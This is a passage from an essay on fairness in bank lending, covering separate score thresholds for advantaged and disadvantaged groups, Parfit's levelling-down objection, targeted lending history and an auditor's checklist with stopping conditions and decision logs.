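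People also disagree about whether equal treatment means treating equal scores alike or equal risks alike. At a score of 0.05, an applicant from A has a 58% chance of being qualified and an applicant from B has a 32% chance, because the communities start from different qualification rates. A bank that gives both the same decision because their scores are equal ignores this difference in risk. To account for it, the bank has to use group membership as evidence about an individual, which anti-discrimination law generally prohibits for race and sex, even when the statistics are correct.

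Levelling down raises a separate problem. The philosopher Derek Parfit pointed out that if equality is good in itself, making the better-off worse off is an improvement in one respect even when it helps nobody. The feedback rule helps B, so the objection applies only to part of what it does. The objection applies fully to the variant that never raises B's threshold above its original level, because that variant closes the gap only by lowering A's rate. A bank can also avoid levelling down in the long run by giving up some profit, so if it chooses not to, A's members bear a loss that the bank could have borne instead.

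Supporters of targeted lending often appeal to history. Rouzer notes that the gap in homeownership between Black and white Americans was 30 percentage points in 2022, wider than in 1960. Some commenters on the CFPB's rule traced such gaps to decades of exclusion from government-backed mortgages, while others called targeted lending programmes reverse discrimination. This history may justify lending more to people whose families lenders once excluded, but it is a poor argument for rejecting more of their applications, even if their neighbours benefit later.

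A stricter threshold for the disadvantaged group, B, needs better evidence than a looser one, because the refusals are immediate and certain, while the later benefit depends on a response that no field study has confirmed. If the bank is wrong about the direction of that response, B gets fewer loans and also becomes less qualified. A looser threshold can also do harm, through defaults or weaker incentives, but at least some people in B get loans they can repay.

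It also matters who defines "qualified" and who chooses the groups. A bank would naturally define "qualified" as likely to repay the bank, while people in B might care more about cheaper credit or about needing less of it. The choice of groups can also hide inequality, as in the example of two villages whose combined average looked fine. The CFPB received about 64,500 comments on its rule, whereas a bank can set a target and choose groups without asking anyone. It should at least consult people from both communities first, including those likely to be refused.

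### What an auditor should ask for

Regulation B's requirements for special purpose programmes are a useful model for auditing a policy, even one they do not cover. The lender needs a written plan that identifies whom the programme should benefit, gives evidence of need, explains why a programme that ignores protected characteristics would not work, and sets an end date or a review date. For a feedback rule, an auditor should also ask for the following.

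| Ask for | Grounds for withholding approval |
|---|---|
| The groups, the target and the legal basis for separate thresholds | The groups are races or sexes, or districts chosen to stand in for them |
| The response model, with a dated forecast for each group | The forecast covers only the gap, or the bank wrote it after seeing the results |
| Evidence of the response direction in each group, near the planned thresholds | The evidence covers only what happens after acceptance and leaves out incentives |
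| The gain, the largest permitted shift and the age of the data | The gain is close to the limit for that delay |
| The method for estimating qualification rates | It uses only the repayment records of accepted applicants |
| Stopping conditions, with numbers | The only condition is that the gap has closed |
| A log of every threshold change | An outsider could not reconstruct a past decision from it |

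The auditor should check that the bank would notice if a stopping condition had been met. With a gain of 0.1 in the main setting, the gap should fall from 25.8 to 22.6 points in the first year. If the bank has the direction wrong, the gap will rise to about 29 points. With outcomes for 1,000 people from each community, the standard error of the measured gap is about 2 points, so the bank could probably tell a rise from a fall after one year. With outcomes for 100, the standard error is about 7 points, and the bank would need about three years. By then, the gap would have widened to almost 37 points if the direction were wrong.

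Reasonable stopping conditions would include a gap more than two standard errors above the forecast, a fall in B's qualification rate below its starting level, and a threshold that stays at its permitted limit for two years in a row. The plan should also specify what the bank will do after stopping, since the gap may widen again under a single threshold.

For each round, the log should record the measured rates and sample sizes, the common threshold, each group's shift, the gain, and the person who approved the change. It should also identify every applicant whose result would have differed under the common threshold. The bank could then offer a second review to those it refused, and the auditor could find out what happened to them.
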